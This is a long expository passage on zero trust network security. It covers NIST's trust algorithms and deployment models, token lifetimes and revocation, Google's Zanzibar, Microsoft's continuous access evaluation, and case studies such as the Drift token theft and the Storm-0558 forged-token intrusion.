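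NIST is stricter about coverage than about timing. Rose and colleagues state that people should be able to reach resources only through an enforcement point, except for some network infrastructure, such as the servers that translate names into addresses. This rule applies the coverage test to connections, but it also gives the engine and the policy administrator a great deal of power, since an intruder who controlled them could approve his own access.

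### How the engine weighs the evidence

The engine decides using a procedure that NIST calls the trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource. Google's engine worked largely this way, since the engineer needed the right group, the right kind of laptop and a high enough tier to use the bug tracker. A score-based algorithm instead gives each piece of evidence a value and a weight, adds up the weighted values and compares the total with a threshold.

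For example, an enterprise might use this formula, in which each value runs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × location

Suppose reading a personnel record requires a score above 0.6 and changing one requires a score above 0.9. The clerk has logged in with two factors from her usual office, so she gets 1 for identity and 1 for location. Her laptop is missing a patch and gets 0.5. Her overall score is 0.85, which lets her read records but not change them. A criteria-based algorithm that required the patch would have denied her any access.

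A score can also let strong evidence of one kind make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. If the clerk used a computer unknown to the enterprise, with a device value of 0, she would still score 0.7 and could read every record. The enterprise could prevent this by also setting a minimum device value, which would bring back a fixed criterion. Rose and colleagues note that administrators will have to tune the weights and thresholds after deployment, because a new system may refuse requests it should approve.

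Trust algorithms also differ in whether they take earlier requests into account. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own, which is faster. A contextual algorithm also uses the requester's recent history, so the enforcement points have to keep sending the engine data on what people do. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally looks at 20 to 30 records a day. A contextual algorithm may send an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100, while a singular one may not detect the change.

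Checking only whether each access is authorized won't stop a thief who has a valid login. Suppose someone steals the clerk's laptop and login and makes 200 requests, each for a different record. A singular algorithm that checks every request will allow all 200, because the clerk is entitled to see those records. A contextual algorithm could raise the alarm about halfway through. The same method might have exposed Philip Cummings's laptop, which went on downloading credit reports with valid codes for two years. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule requires only the authorization check, so it would not have helped in either case.

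Rose and colleagues think that a trust algorithm should ideally be contextual, though not every enterprise has the infrastructure for it. They expect a contextual algorithm to help even against an intruder who stays close to the normal pattern. That seems optimistic, since a thief who took 25 records a day during office hours would look a lot like the clerk. They also warn that repeatedly asking people to log in again during routine work will make an enterprise's systems hard to use.

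### What lies behind the checkpoint

In NIST's airport example, the security checkpoint is the enforcement point, and the boarding area beyond it is the implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues define this zone as an area where everyone is trusted to at least the level of the last check. They advise making the zone as small as possible by moving the checks closer to the resources, because an enforcement point cannot apply further policies to traffic that has passed it. Their four deployment models leave zones of quite different sizes.

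The clerk's agent and gateway follow the device agent and gateway model, which leaves the smallest zone. Each resource has its own gateway directly in front of it, as if the airport posted a guard at the door of every aircraft, so someone who gets past one gateway reaches only one resource. The model suits enterprises that manage their devices well and have resources that can communicate with a gateway.

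Some older databases cannot do that. The enclave model puts one gateway at the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data center, and the whole group becomes the implicit trust zone, like an airport concourse with its own checkpoint. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually and people may see resources they have no privileges to use. This may be acceptable for three databases that serve the same team. But if a company put its whole data center behind one gateway, an intruder who got through would be in much the same position as the thief on the old office network.

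The resource portal model requires no software on the user's device, which makes it easier to admit partners and employees with their own laptops. All requests go through a single gateway, and the trusted zone behind it can contain one resource or an enclave. The portal can examine a device only while it is connected, so the enterprise may not know whether the device picked up malicious software between connections. BeyondCorp's access proxy resembles a portal, but Google admits only devices that it manages and monitors, and it sets separate rules for each application.

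Application sandboxing divides up the user's device instead. Approved applications run in isolated compartments, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program on the device. The compartments may protect the approved applications if malware infects the rest of the device. The size of the trusted zone beyond the enforcement point still depends on where that point is.

### Checks between cloud services

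A cloud application may consist of many small services that run in different data centers and call one another to complete a single task. A gateway in front of the application checks only the calls from outside. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023, SP 800-207A) extends NIST's architecture to the calls between services. Google's BeyondProd deals with the same problem.

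A small proxy, called a sidecar, runs beside each service. It intercepts all traffic in and out of the service and acts as the service's enforcement point, so the implicit trust zone shrinks to a single service. Other proxies check traffic entering or leaving a cluster of services, and a central system distributes the policies to all the proxies.

These policies can be much more precise than firewall rules. A firewall rule might let any machine in one part of the network connect to any machine in another part on a certain port. In one of Chandramouli and Butcher's examples, a rule names two services and allows the first only to fetch data from the public section of the second. An intruder who took over the first service could not use that connection to change data or read the private sections.

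They also require enforcement points that cannot be bypassed, can be verified, and are independent of the application's code. This is nearly the definition of a reference monitor, although a proxy separate from the application may still be tampered with in other ways.

SP 800-207A is more exact about timing than the 2020 document. Chandramouli and Butcher write that a service would ideally authenticate itself for each request, but they consider the delay too disruptive. A service therefore authenticates itself once per connection, and the enterprise keeps connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes. They are stricter about authorization, requiring the system to confirm as part of each request to a service that the user may act on the specific resources named in that request.

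If the clerk's database were part of such an application, two services in constant contact might authenticate each other 16 to 32 times in her eight-hour day. The system would check her own authority 200 times, although some of those checks might only consult permissions recorded in a token she received earlier. BeyondCorp similarly reuses the result of an identity check for a while but checks the person's permissions on every request. Saving time on identity checks is sensible because people's permissions change far more often than their identities.

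### Hybrid networks and NIST's example builds

Rose and colleagues call the tenets "the ideal goal" and say that an enterprise may not fully implement all of them. They expect most enterprises to combine zero trust with perimeter defenses indefinitely and to convert one business process at a time. An organization that already has a network can rarely build a pure zero trust architecture from scratch.

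*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207) suggests running a newly converted process in reporting-only mode for a while. The system then grants most requests and logs them, so administrators can compare the traffic with their draft policy. It still refuses obvious cases, such as requests from network addresses that attackers are known to control. An enterprise can therefore have its enforcement points in place some time before they refuse many requests.

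While preparing SP 800-207, NIST invited vendors to present their zero trust products and concluded that the technology was not mature enough for widespread adoption. No single product supplied all the necessary components, and few components worked for every kind of workflow in an enterprise. The final version of NIST's practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35, 2025), reports on a project with 24 vendors to put the architecture into practice. According to NIST, the project produced 19 example implementations from commercial off-the-shelf products. Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust* reports that the work took four years and covered branch offices, a mix of company and cloud systems, and staff on public Wi-Fi in coffee shops.

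NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a supplement to the guide, describes how the team set up a laboratory with the applications and services of a typical enterprise, then added zero trust components in stages. The first three builds protected only resources on the enterprise's premises. They had no dedicated policy engine or policy administrator and relied mainly on products that manage identities and protect devices. Later builds added cloud resources, and some used microsegmentation, which puts each resource or small group of resources on its own section of the network behind a gateway.

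The builds showed that an enterprise could assemble a working zero trust architecture from products on the market, which NIST's earlier survey of vendors had left in doubt. They did not set a standard that an enterprise can pass or fail, because NIST describes zero trust as concepts and principles, "not a set of technical specifications that can be complied with." They are also weak evidence of how hard it is to convert an existing company, because NIST's team had set up the laboratory itself and already had a good idea of what was on the network. Google spent years finding out what devices its employees used and which services they depended on.

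## How long is an access decision relied on after it is made?

NIST lets an enterprise open a session based on a check made "sometime recently", and Google's engine looks up a device tier that another program worked out earlier. Any busy system has to remember some of its decisions, because repeating all the work for every request would slow it down. The danger is a stale decision, a remembered authorization still in use after the authority behind it has changed. The freshness test depends a good deal on whether a change in authority takes a second or a day to reach the remembered decisions.

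### Remembered decisions in the 1970s

Searching an access control list whenever a program read a word of memory would have made Multics far too slow. As Saltzer explains, the system consulted the list once and then relied on a descriptor, a table entry giving a segment's location and the permission to read, write or execute it. Each running computation had its own table. When Jones's program wanted to read the inventory file, the following happened:

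1. The program asked the supervisor to add the file to its memory.
2. The supervisor compared the program's identifier with the file's access control list.
3. If the list allowed access, the supervisor wrote a descriptor with the same permissions into the program's table.
4. From then on, the processor checked every read against the descriptor and did not go back to the list.

The descriptor stored an earlier access decision. For each list, Multics kept pointers to all the descriptors it had made from that list, so when the owner removed Jones, Multics immediately updated her descriptor and her next read failed. Multics therefore passed the freshness test for changes to a list, even though the check in step 4 used a copy. This was easier because all the lists and copies were in one computer system, under one supervisor.

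Partly because of this problem, the designers dropped a more ambitious idea, which was to let an entry on a list name a small program that would run before the system granted access. The program could have limited access to certain hours, for example, or asked another user for approval. Running it on every read would have added too much overhead. Running it only at step 1 would have broken the rule that the system check every reference, and would have made access hard to withdraw on a machine that ran for long periods without stopping. Designers face the same choice under NIST's fourth tenet, which allows access to depend on the time and place.

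In the second part of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder returned to the drawbacks of remembering access decisions, using simplified designs. In one, a program holds an unforgeable ticket for each object it may use, and the ticket alone grants access. This makes checking quick. But suppose Doe gives Smith a ticket to a file and then realizes that the file contains confidential information. Doe cannot disable Smith's ticket, and Smith may have given copies to others. Unless the designers add another control, Doe can revoke access only by destroying the file, which also cuts off everyone he still trusts.

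In the other design, the hardware checks the file's access control list on every reference, so removing Smith from the list blocks his next attempt. Each access then takes several trips to memory. To save time, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that the processor copy Smith's permission into a hidden "shadow" register when he first uses the file, then check only the copy. A later change to the list does not affect copies already loaded. The remedy was to clear every shadow register in every processor, so that the next use of any of them requires a new check of the list.

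Saltzer and Schroeder called the effect of the shadow registers on revocation "minor". That description is generous, given that they had written a few pages earlier that remembered results must be systematically updated. It suggests that they were willing to give up quite a lot for speed.

Multics cut Jones off at her next read, so it also favored the owner over the user in the dilemma about files in use. Distributed systems mostly let the user continue for a while, often because they have no quick way to stop her.

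### Cookies, tokens and cached policy

After a website checks a user's password, it gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. Programs that call one another over the internet often do the same with a bearer token, a digital credential that grants access to whoever presents it. Cookies and bearer tokens resemble Smith's ticket more than Jones's descriptor, because the visitor holds the copy and the owner of the data cannot reach it.

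Microsoft Entra ID, the service that handles logins for Microsoft 365, issues two kinds of token. An access token opens a resource, such as a mailbox, and lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024). A refresh token lasts 14 days or more and is used to get new access tokens from Entra. At each renewal, Entra can recheck the account and the company's policies and refuse to issue a new access token.

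Between renewals, the mail server ordinarily does not contact Entra. It verifies the token's digital signature, which nobody can forge without Entra's signing key, and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, 2026, reporting tests by the security firm ERNW). If an administrator disables a stolen account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token the thief already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

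Servers may also keep copies of policy. For example, Microsoft's email and file services hold a synchronized copy of a company's rules about network location, so they can quickly check where a request comes from without contacting Entra. A change to the rules doesn't affect this check until the copy is updated.

These remembered decisions all expire at different times. Windows Active Directory's *How Entra handles token lifetimes* warns that cookies, refresh tokens and session settings together determine how long a person stays signed in. An administrator who looks only at the access token's expiry time will probably misjudge that duration.

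### The arithmetic of token lifetimes

Suppose a program makes 10 requests a second to a database, using an access token that lasts 60 minutes. An administrator withdraws the program's authority at a random moment in the token's life. The token may have anything from 0 to 60 minutes left, with every value equally likely, so on average it has 30. In that time the program makes 18,000 requests that the database should have refused. In general, for a token that lasts T seconds and a program that makes r requests a second:

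average number of stale requests = r × T ÷ 2

A 5-minute token reduces the average to 1,500 requests. Alternatively, the company could keep the 60-minute token and have the issuer send the database a message when it withdraws authority. If the message takes 15 seconds to arrive, the program completes about 150 requests before then.

Each method puts a different load on the central service that makes the decisions. The table assumes that 10,000 such programs are running.

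| Method | Average stale access | Stale requests per program | Central load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 30 minutes | 18,000 | 3 renewals a second |
| 5-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 1,500 | 33 renewals a second |
| 60-minute token and a 15-second signal | 15 seconds | 150 | 3 renewals a second, plus a message for each revocation |
| Central check of every request | Close to zero | Close to zero | 100,000 checks a second |

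Cutting the token's lifetime to a twelfth cuts stale access to a twelfth, but it also makes renewals twelve times as frequent. If the company shortened the lifetime to a single request, it would be checking every request centrally. Signals take far less work because the issuer sends one only when somebody loses access. But the database cannot easily distinguish a lost signal from a day without changes, so the token still needs an expiry time as a fallback.

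The average of half a lifetime assumes that the program waits for its token to expire before it gets another. A thief with a refresh token can renew sooner if the issuer allows it. If he renews every minute, he always holds an access token with at least 59 minutes left, so after revocation he keeps access for nearly twice as long as the table indicates.

In one standard way of checking tokens centrally, the issuer hands out a token that is a meaningless string, and the server that receives it must query the issuer to find out what it permits. Entra does not offer this. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that querying the issuer on every request would take too many resources and would not scale.

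### Zanzibar

Google has shown that central checks can work on a very large scale. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services use to decide who may do what with which object. The system holds more than two trillion permission records and runs on more than 10,000 servers. During a week in December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million checks a second, about 42 times the load in the last row of the table.

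Zanzibar's servers also answered ordinary checks quickly. At its worst that week, the median response time Pang and colleagues measured was about 3 milliseconds, and 99.9% of answers came within about 93 milliseconds. Search needs this speed because one page of results can require tens or hundreds of checks.

Google's services have to refuse their users if Zanzibar returns no decision, so an outage would lock people out of their photos and documents. Google kept Zanzibar's global downtime below two minutes a quarter for three years. A smaller company could run a smaller system, but its services would depend on that system in the same way.

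Zanzibar answers most checks from a recent snapshot of permissions rather than the latest ones, which it might have to fetch from another continent. It keeps copies around the world and usually reads the snapshot from the nearest one. It also rounds the snapshot's time to a coarse step, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share the same result.

This could go badly wrong. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add something confidential to the document. If the next check uses a snapshot from before the removal, Bob can read the addition. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem, and prevent it as follows:

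1. When Charlie saves his addition, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar answers this from the latest permissions.
2. The answer includes a "zookie", a short code that contains the time of the check. The document service stores it with the new version.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with its question about him.
4. Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the time in the zookie. Alice had already removed Bob by then, so the check fails.

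A check with a very recent zookie may need a slow request to another region. Checks with a zookie more than ten seconds old are about a hundred times as common, and Zanzibar can usually answer them from nearby data.

If Charlie adds nothing, Bob may be able to read the old version for a short time after Alice removes him. The delay varies, but the nearby copies usually seem to lag by less than about ten seconds. Allowing some staleness here is sensible, since Bob could have copied the old version while he still had access. It also partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's dilemma, because a system can apply strict checks to new information and looser ones to what a person was already free to read.

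Services that query Zanzibar often identify a user by an authentication token, and Zanzibar cannot detect on its own that a token has been stolen. If somebody steals Bob's token, Zanzibar will correctly confirm that Bob may read the document, and the service will let the thief read it.

### Signals when something changes

Saltzer had noticed in Multics that detecting an event could be better than repeating a check on a timer. If a user accidentally hung up while the computer was sending output, the next caller on the same telephone line could take over her session. The system could have made everyone log in again every few minutes, but Saltzer thought that detecting the broken connection automatically would be "far more reassuring".

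Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes, which it called a "blunt object", and found that this made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risk. Its alternative is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra and the servers that accept its tokens notify each other of important changes. The evaluation is less continuous than the name suggests because, apart from rules about network location, the server goes on accepting a token until the token expires or a message about its user arrives.

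Suppose the thief with the sales manager's laptop is reading her email, and the mail server supports continuous access evaluation. The manager reports the theft, and an administrator revokes her sessions.

1. Entra sends the mail server a message that it has revoked access for the manager's account.
2. The thief's email program presents its access token, which has not expired. The server checks the token, finds the message about the account and refuses the request.
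3. The refusal contains an instruction to discard the token and go back to Entra for a new one.
4. Entra evaluates the account again and asks for a fresh login. The thief is locked out unless he can also supply the password and any second factor.

Entra sends similar messages when an administrator disables an account, deletes it, or turns on multifactor authentication for it, when someone changes its password, and when Microsoft's software detects that the user is at high risk. Microsoft says that without such messages, its Azure DevOps service for software projects may take up to an hour to react after an account is deleted.

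The messages have a common standard, which matters because many companies buy their login service from one vendor and their applications from others. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the types of event one system can send so that another can reduce a user's or device's access. A second standard, the Shared Signals Framework, covers delivery. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, approved both in September 2025. Implementers first tested their products against the final versions the following month, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

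The companion document on making vendors' products work together is not yet final. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided in September 2026 to revise the profile and restart the review. The new review takes at least 75 days, so the profile is unlikely to be final before December.

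### How fast and how widely Microsoft's signals work

Microsoft aims to respond in "near real time", but warns that a message may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. At 10 requests a second, that worst case would allow 9,000 stale requests, half the average for an ordinary 60-minute token. Network location rules take effect instantly because the server can apply its own copy of them.

ERNW's testers usually saw much shorter delays. SharePoint and Teams, Microsoft's file-sharing and chat services, mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, frequently took up to 5 minutes, even after a password reset. Changes of network location took effect immediately every time. These figures are rough because the testers made only three measurements for each service and event.

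Changes to a person's permissions can take far longer to apply. Microsoft says a change to a group's membership or a company's access policy may take up to a day, though it has reduced this to two hours for some policy changes. Suppose access to the personnel database in the NIST example depends on membership in a group, and the database follows the same schedule. If the human resources clerk moves to another department and her manager removes her from the group, she could still make all 140 of her remaining requests that day. Her account is in good order and her password is unchanged, so none of the events on Microsoft's list has occurred.

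An administrator can speed this up by revoking the clerk's sessions, which forces her to log in again, but must remember to do so. The 1975 rule was about changes in authority like hers. Microsoft's signals are fastest when an account may be compromised and slowest when an honest employee's authority changes. That priority is reasonable, but a company that relies on the signals alone will fail the freshness test whenever people change jobs.

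Microsoft also makes an exception for people editing a document together. They may keep their access until they close the document or the Office program, or for up to an hour if the company has rules about network location. An administrator can reduce the hour to 15 minutes. Designers have long had to choose whether to revoke access to a file in use, and here Microsoft mostly chose not to disrupt the work. Microsoft does not promptly revoke access for guest accounts, which companies create for outsiders.

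Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW's testers requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and could inspect those for 740 of them. Only 33 (about 4.5%) supported continuous access evaluation. Microsoft's services for storing encryption keys and managing cloud resources showed no sign of it. Other companies cannot add it directly to their own applications because Microsoft offers no public interface for it. This count weights all services equally, but the 33 include the email, file and chat services where many companies keep much of their sensitive data.

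Even when a service supports the signals, their use depends on the program that requests the token. Insinuator reports that Microsoft's programs regularly requested ordinary tokens instead of revocable ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) suggests that this may be for compatibility with older software, and argues that Microsoft's programs should by now use revocable tokens whenever they can.

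The signals can also make matters worse, because Microsoft lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours now that it can revoke them early. Microsoft maintains that this does not weaken security, but a thief who copies a 28-hour token unnoticed could use it for more than a day instead of about an hour. If an administrator makes a change that produces no signal, the program in the earlier example would make 504,000 stale requests on average with a 28-hour token, compared with 18,000 with a 60-minute token. Only 7 of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens in the tests, and companies can restore the normal lifetime by setting how often people must sign in.

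### Stolen tokens and device keys

A revocation signal helps only after somebody decides to revoke access. Binding a token to a device key can stop some thieves before then. The issuer ties the token to a secret key on the device, like the one that identifies a Google laptop. Whoever presents the token must prove that they also hold the key, which a thief who has copied only the token cannot do.

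Microsoft calls its version token protection. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it requires device-bound tokens so that an attacker cannot use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens. Insinuator considers it a necessary complement to continuous access evaluation. Without it, a thief with a refresh token can request an ordinary access token, which Entra's signals do not revoke.

Binding a token helps establish the source of a request but doesn't make the access decision any more current. After the clerk's transfer, her laptop still holds the right key, so her bound token is as stale as an unbound one. Malicious software on the laptop could also use the key without copying it. If the company binds only the refresh token, a thief can still copy an access token and use it until it expires.

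A theft in August 2025 showed how much a valid token can permit. Salesloft, a software company, owned Drift, a chat tool for corporate websites. Many of its customers kept their sales and support records in Salesforce and had authorized Drift to read them using tokens, so that no one had to log in each time. Google's threat intelligence team reported that intruders used stolen Drift tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruders searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google's team estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

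Salesforce could have checked every one of those requests against the latest permissions and still allowed them. The customers had authorized Drift and had not withdrawn that authorization, so no decision was stale until August 20. The intruders had at least ten days of access that would have passed these checks. Ten days is 480 times the half hour that a 60-minute token remains usable, on average, after revocation. Asking customers' employees for a second login factor would not have helped either, because the tokens worked without a login.

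If Salesloft had bound the tokens to a key on Drift's servers, a copied token would have been useless elsewhere. But the intruders reportedly took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems, so they might have been able to use the key too. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records. A contextual algorithm like the one NIST describes might also have raised an alarm when a chat tool began exporting support records in bulk.

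## Which accesses are never checked in a zero trust network?

Some accesses in a zero trust network get no check, or only a check on the wrong party. Shorter tokens and faster signals don't fix this, because they only improve checks the network already makes. Rose and colleagues want every access to a resource to go through an enforcement point, but real companies have equipment, programs and repair routes that don't fit this design. The gaps fall roughly into seven groups: old protocols and equipment, traffic behind an enclave gateway, an application's database account, service accounts, outside software services, emergency accounts, and backup or recovery paths.

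### Old equipment and enclaves

Suppose a hospital laboratory has an old blood analyzer that accepts commands from any machine that can connect to it. Its protocol does not include a user's identity, so the analyzer cannot distinguish a technician from an intruder. The hospital cannot add a check to the analyzer, and replacing it may cost more than the risk seems to justify. Google's holes for printers and SSH had similar causes.

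Other equipment goes unchecked because the administrators don't know about it. Rose and colleagues discuss "shadow IT", equipment that the enterprise owns but doesn't manage like the rest, and concede that a complete census of equipment may be impossible. A gateway protects only what somebody has put behind it. Monitoring the network can reveal some of these machines. Inspection tools may be unable to read much of the traffic, possibly most of it, but they can usually read the addresses at both ends, which is often enough to show that a connection went around the gateway.

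The hospital could put the analyzer in an enclave, along with the computer that stores its results and a maintenance PC. The gateway would check every technician who connects from outside, but it would not check connections among the three machines. An intruder who took over the maintenance PC could send commands to the analyzer without passing through the gateway again. The risk grows if somebody later adds the patient database to the enclave.

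### The payroll application

A check can also miss the access that matters. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees puts its payroll application behind a proxy like Google's. Each employee may read her own payslips, and three payroll clerks may read everyone's. The application stores the payslips in a database and logs in to it with a single account, `payroll_app`, which can read all 2,000 employees' records. Developers often choose this arrangement because one account is much easier to manage than 2,000.

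Maria, an engineer whose employee number is 1187, wants to see her March payslip.

1. Her browser sends the request to the proxy, which checks her identity, her laptop and her right to use the payroll application. It forwards the request.
2. The application takes the number 1187 from the request and queries the database for that record.
3. The database checks that `payroll_app` may read payslips, and returns the record.
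4. The application displays the payslip to Maria.

| Access | What checks it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Maria opens the payroll application | The proxy | Maria |
| The application reads from the database | The database | `payroll_app` |
| Maria reads record 1187 | Only the application's own code, if the developers wrote a check | Maria, if at all |

If the developers forgot that last check, Maria can change 1187 to 1188 in her request and read a colleague's payslip. The proxy lets the request through because she may use the application, and the database returns the record because `payroll_app` may read every record. Both decisions are correct, but neither component checks whether Maria may read record 1188, so the system fails the coverage test for the objects its employees care about most.

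An intruder who takes over the application can read all 2,000 records through `payroll_app`, even if the developers wrote every check properly, because he controls the code that contains the checks.

NIST's contextual algorithm looks for unusual behavior, but it might not catch the intruder. The `payroll_app` account presumably reads every record whenever the company pays its staff, so at the database a theft on payday could look like an ordinary payroll run. The database's log would also list the same account for every read. To identify who was behind a particular read, investigators would need the application's log, which the intruder may have altered.

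Adding the missing check to the application takes little work and stops Maria, but it doesn't stop the intruder. For stronger protection, the application could pass proof of Maria's identity to the database, which would then apply the rule about who may read which payslip, much as Google's BeyondProd does with its tickets. The company would also have to remove the broad account, or the intruder could keep using it. Even then, an intruder who captured one clerk's proof could read all 2,000 records.

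### Service accounts and outside software

A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. Suppose a program copies employees' hours into the payroll database at two every morning. Nobody is there to supply a second factor, so the program uses a password stored in a file, and anyone who can read the file can log in as the program. The policy engine can still check the account's permissions, but it has much less evidence about who is using the account. Rose and colleagues warn that software doing administrative work may face weaker authentication requirements than a person, such as a single key instead of two factors. An attacker might also trick the software into acting on the attacker's behalf.

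Cloud providers also have service credentials, and customers may have no control over how they work. *DEF CON 33*, an account by the security-testing company NetSPI of talks at the 2025 hacker conference, reports that service-to-service tokens accepted by Exchange Online gave almost unlimited access, with no logging and no enforcement of customers' access policies.

Data held in outside software services is beyond the company's own enforcement points. In 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift's cloud to export support records from Salesforce's. Their requests would not have gone through a proxy in front of a customer's internal applications, however good it was, so only Salesforce could check them. The customer could limit the intruders' access only through the permissions it had granted Drift and any further restrictions Salesforce offered.

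### Emergencies and backups

An emergency account is a login that administrators keep for when the normal login service fails. It cannot depend on that service, so companies tend to exempt it from some of the usual checks, such as those on the device or the second factor. It also needs broad powers, because nobody knows in advance what will break. It may therefore be the most powerful account in the company, protected by a long password in a safe. This is defensible if very few people can open the safe and every use of the account sets off an alarm. Without the alarm, an intruder who learned the password could bypass the policy engine indefinitely.

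Backups let people reach the same data by a different route. If the company copies its payroll database to a storage service every night, the proxy and the payroll application don't protect the copy. A storage administrator who isn't allowed to see salaries may be able to open it. Encrypting the copy with a key that the storage staff don't have would prevent this, but then somebody has to protect the key and be able to find it in an emergency.

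Recovery can also undo changes in authority. Suppose the payroll database keeps its list of authorized clerks alongside the payslips. A clerk moves to another department on March 10, and her manager removes her from the list. On March 20 a disk fails, and the administrators restore the copy from March 9. The clerk is back on the list, so every later check will work correctly but grant her access that the company has withdrawn. This is a good reason to apply the rule during recovery, as Saltzer and Schroeder required. The administrators would have to reapply the changes made after March 9 before letting anyone back in.

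### Why intruders target the login service and the policy engine

An identity provider is the service that logs people in and confirms their identity to applications, as Entra does for Microsoft's customers. Suppose 300 of a company's applications rely on one identity provider. Each has its own check, so an intruder who breaks into one application still faces a check at the other 299. But all 300 checks rely on statements from the identity provider, so if the intruder can forge those statements, he can get into any of the applications as any user.

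The policy engine and policy administrator are just as critical for authorization. Rose and colleagues point out that an employee with access to the engine's rules could change them without approval or make a mistake that disrupts the enterprise. A compromised policy administrator could connect a device that the engine would have refused. Even reading the rules helps an attacker find which accounts can reach the data he wants. The proposed safeguards are fairly conventional: log and audit every configuration change, and let only dedicated administrator accounts reach the policies.

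In NIST's architecture, resources cannot connect to each other without the policy administrator's permission, so an attacker who can't gain access may still be able to halt the enterprise's work by flooding the policy administrator with traffic. A cloud provider could also halt it by accident. Rose and colleagues suggest running the enforcement in several places, although each extra copy must also be protected.

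### The forged tokens of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online by forging the tokens that identify users. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. Microsoft counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The standard account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

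Anyone with one of Microsoft's signing keys can make a token for any user the key covers. The attack worked like this:

1. Storm-0558 got hold of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal email.
2. It wrote tokens that named its victims and signed them with the key.
3. It presented the tokens to the mail service, including tokens for accounts at government departments.
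4. The mail service should have rejected those, because a consumer key cannot vouch for a work account. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without adequately updating the software that distinguished them. The service accepted the tokens.

Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The mail service did check the tokens, and no administrator had withdrawn the victims' access to their own mailboxes. The service failed to check correctly where the tokens came from. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the authentication system "accepted a token that it had not issued." More frequent checks would not have helped, because each one would have accepted the same forged signature.

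A stateful token would probably have stopped the forgery. The login system records each stateful token in a database when it issues the token, and checks for that record when somebody presents it. A forged token has no record, even if its signature is valid. The Board reports that Google had reworked its identity system to rely on stateful tokens as much as possible, in response to attacks like Operation Aurora. Google's analysts also linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, so Microsoft had faced much the same adversary without rebuilding its tokens in this way. The lookup doesn't work, however, for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

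Amazon's cloud service instead has the customer's software sign each request, and the signature authorizes only that one action. A thief who copies a signed request can repeat it but cannot alter it.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that analyzed a log of opened mailbox items. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day. The log came only with a more expensive license. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted that compromise recording would work well on computers, but in this case it revealed an intrusion that the access checks had missed.

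### How a 2016 key still worked in 2023

In the same intrusion, Microsoft also failed the life cycle test. It had intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until the process contributed to a major outage in 2021, and then it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up the manual process or finished automating it.

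Nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and by March 2024 it favored one in which operational errors let key material leave the secure signing system. The group would then have used a compromised engineer's account to find it in a debugging environment, where engineers examine faulty software. Microsoft found no evidence that the key had been in that environment. If the hypothesis is right, the weak point was maintenance, which is on Saltzer and Schroeder's list.

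Microsoft also suspected a connection between the 2023 theft and a break-in in 2021. It had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and given one of that company's engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. In 2021 the group captured a token through the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. The connection remains unproven, but the break-in shows how an acquisition can bring unexamined machines into a network. NIST's fifth tenet, under which no device is trusted by default, is meant to prevent this.

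### Flaws in commercial zero trust products

Many companies buy their enforcement points as a service. Zero trust network access products put the vendor's cloud between employees and applications, so the vendor's software checks each person who connects. In August 2025, researchers from the security firm AmberWolf presented flaws in three of these products, made by Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. According to the abstract of their DEF CON talk, *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), such products inherit weaknesses from older VPNs and add new ones through the cloud.

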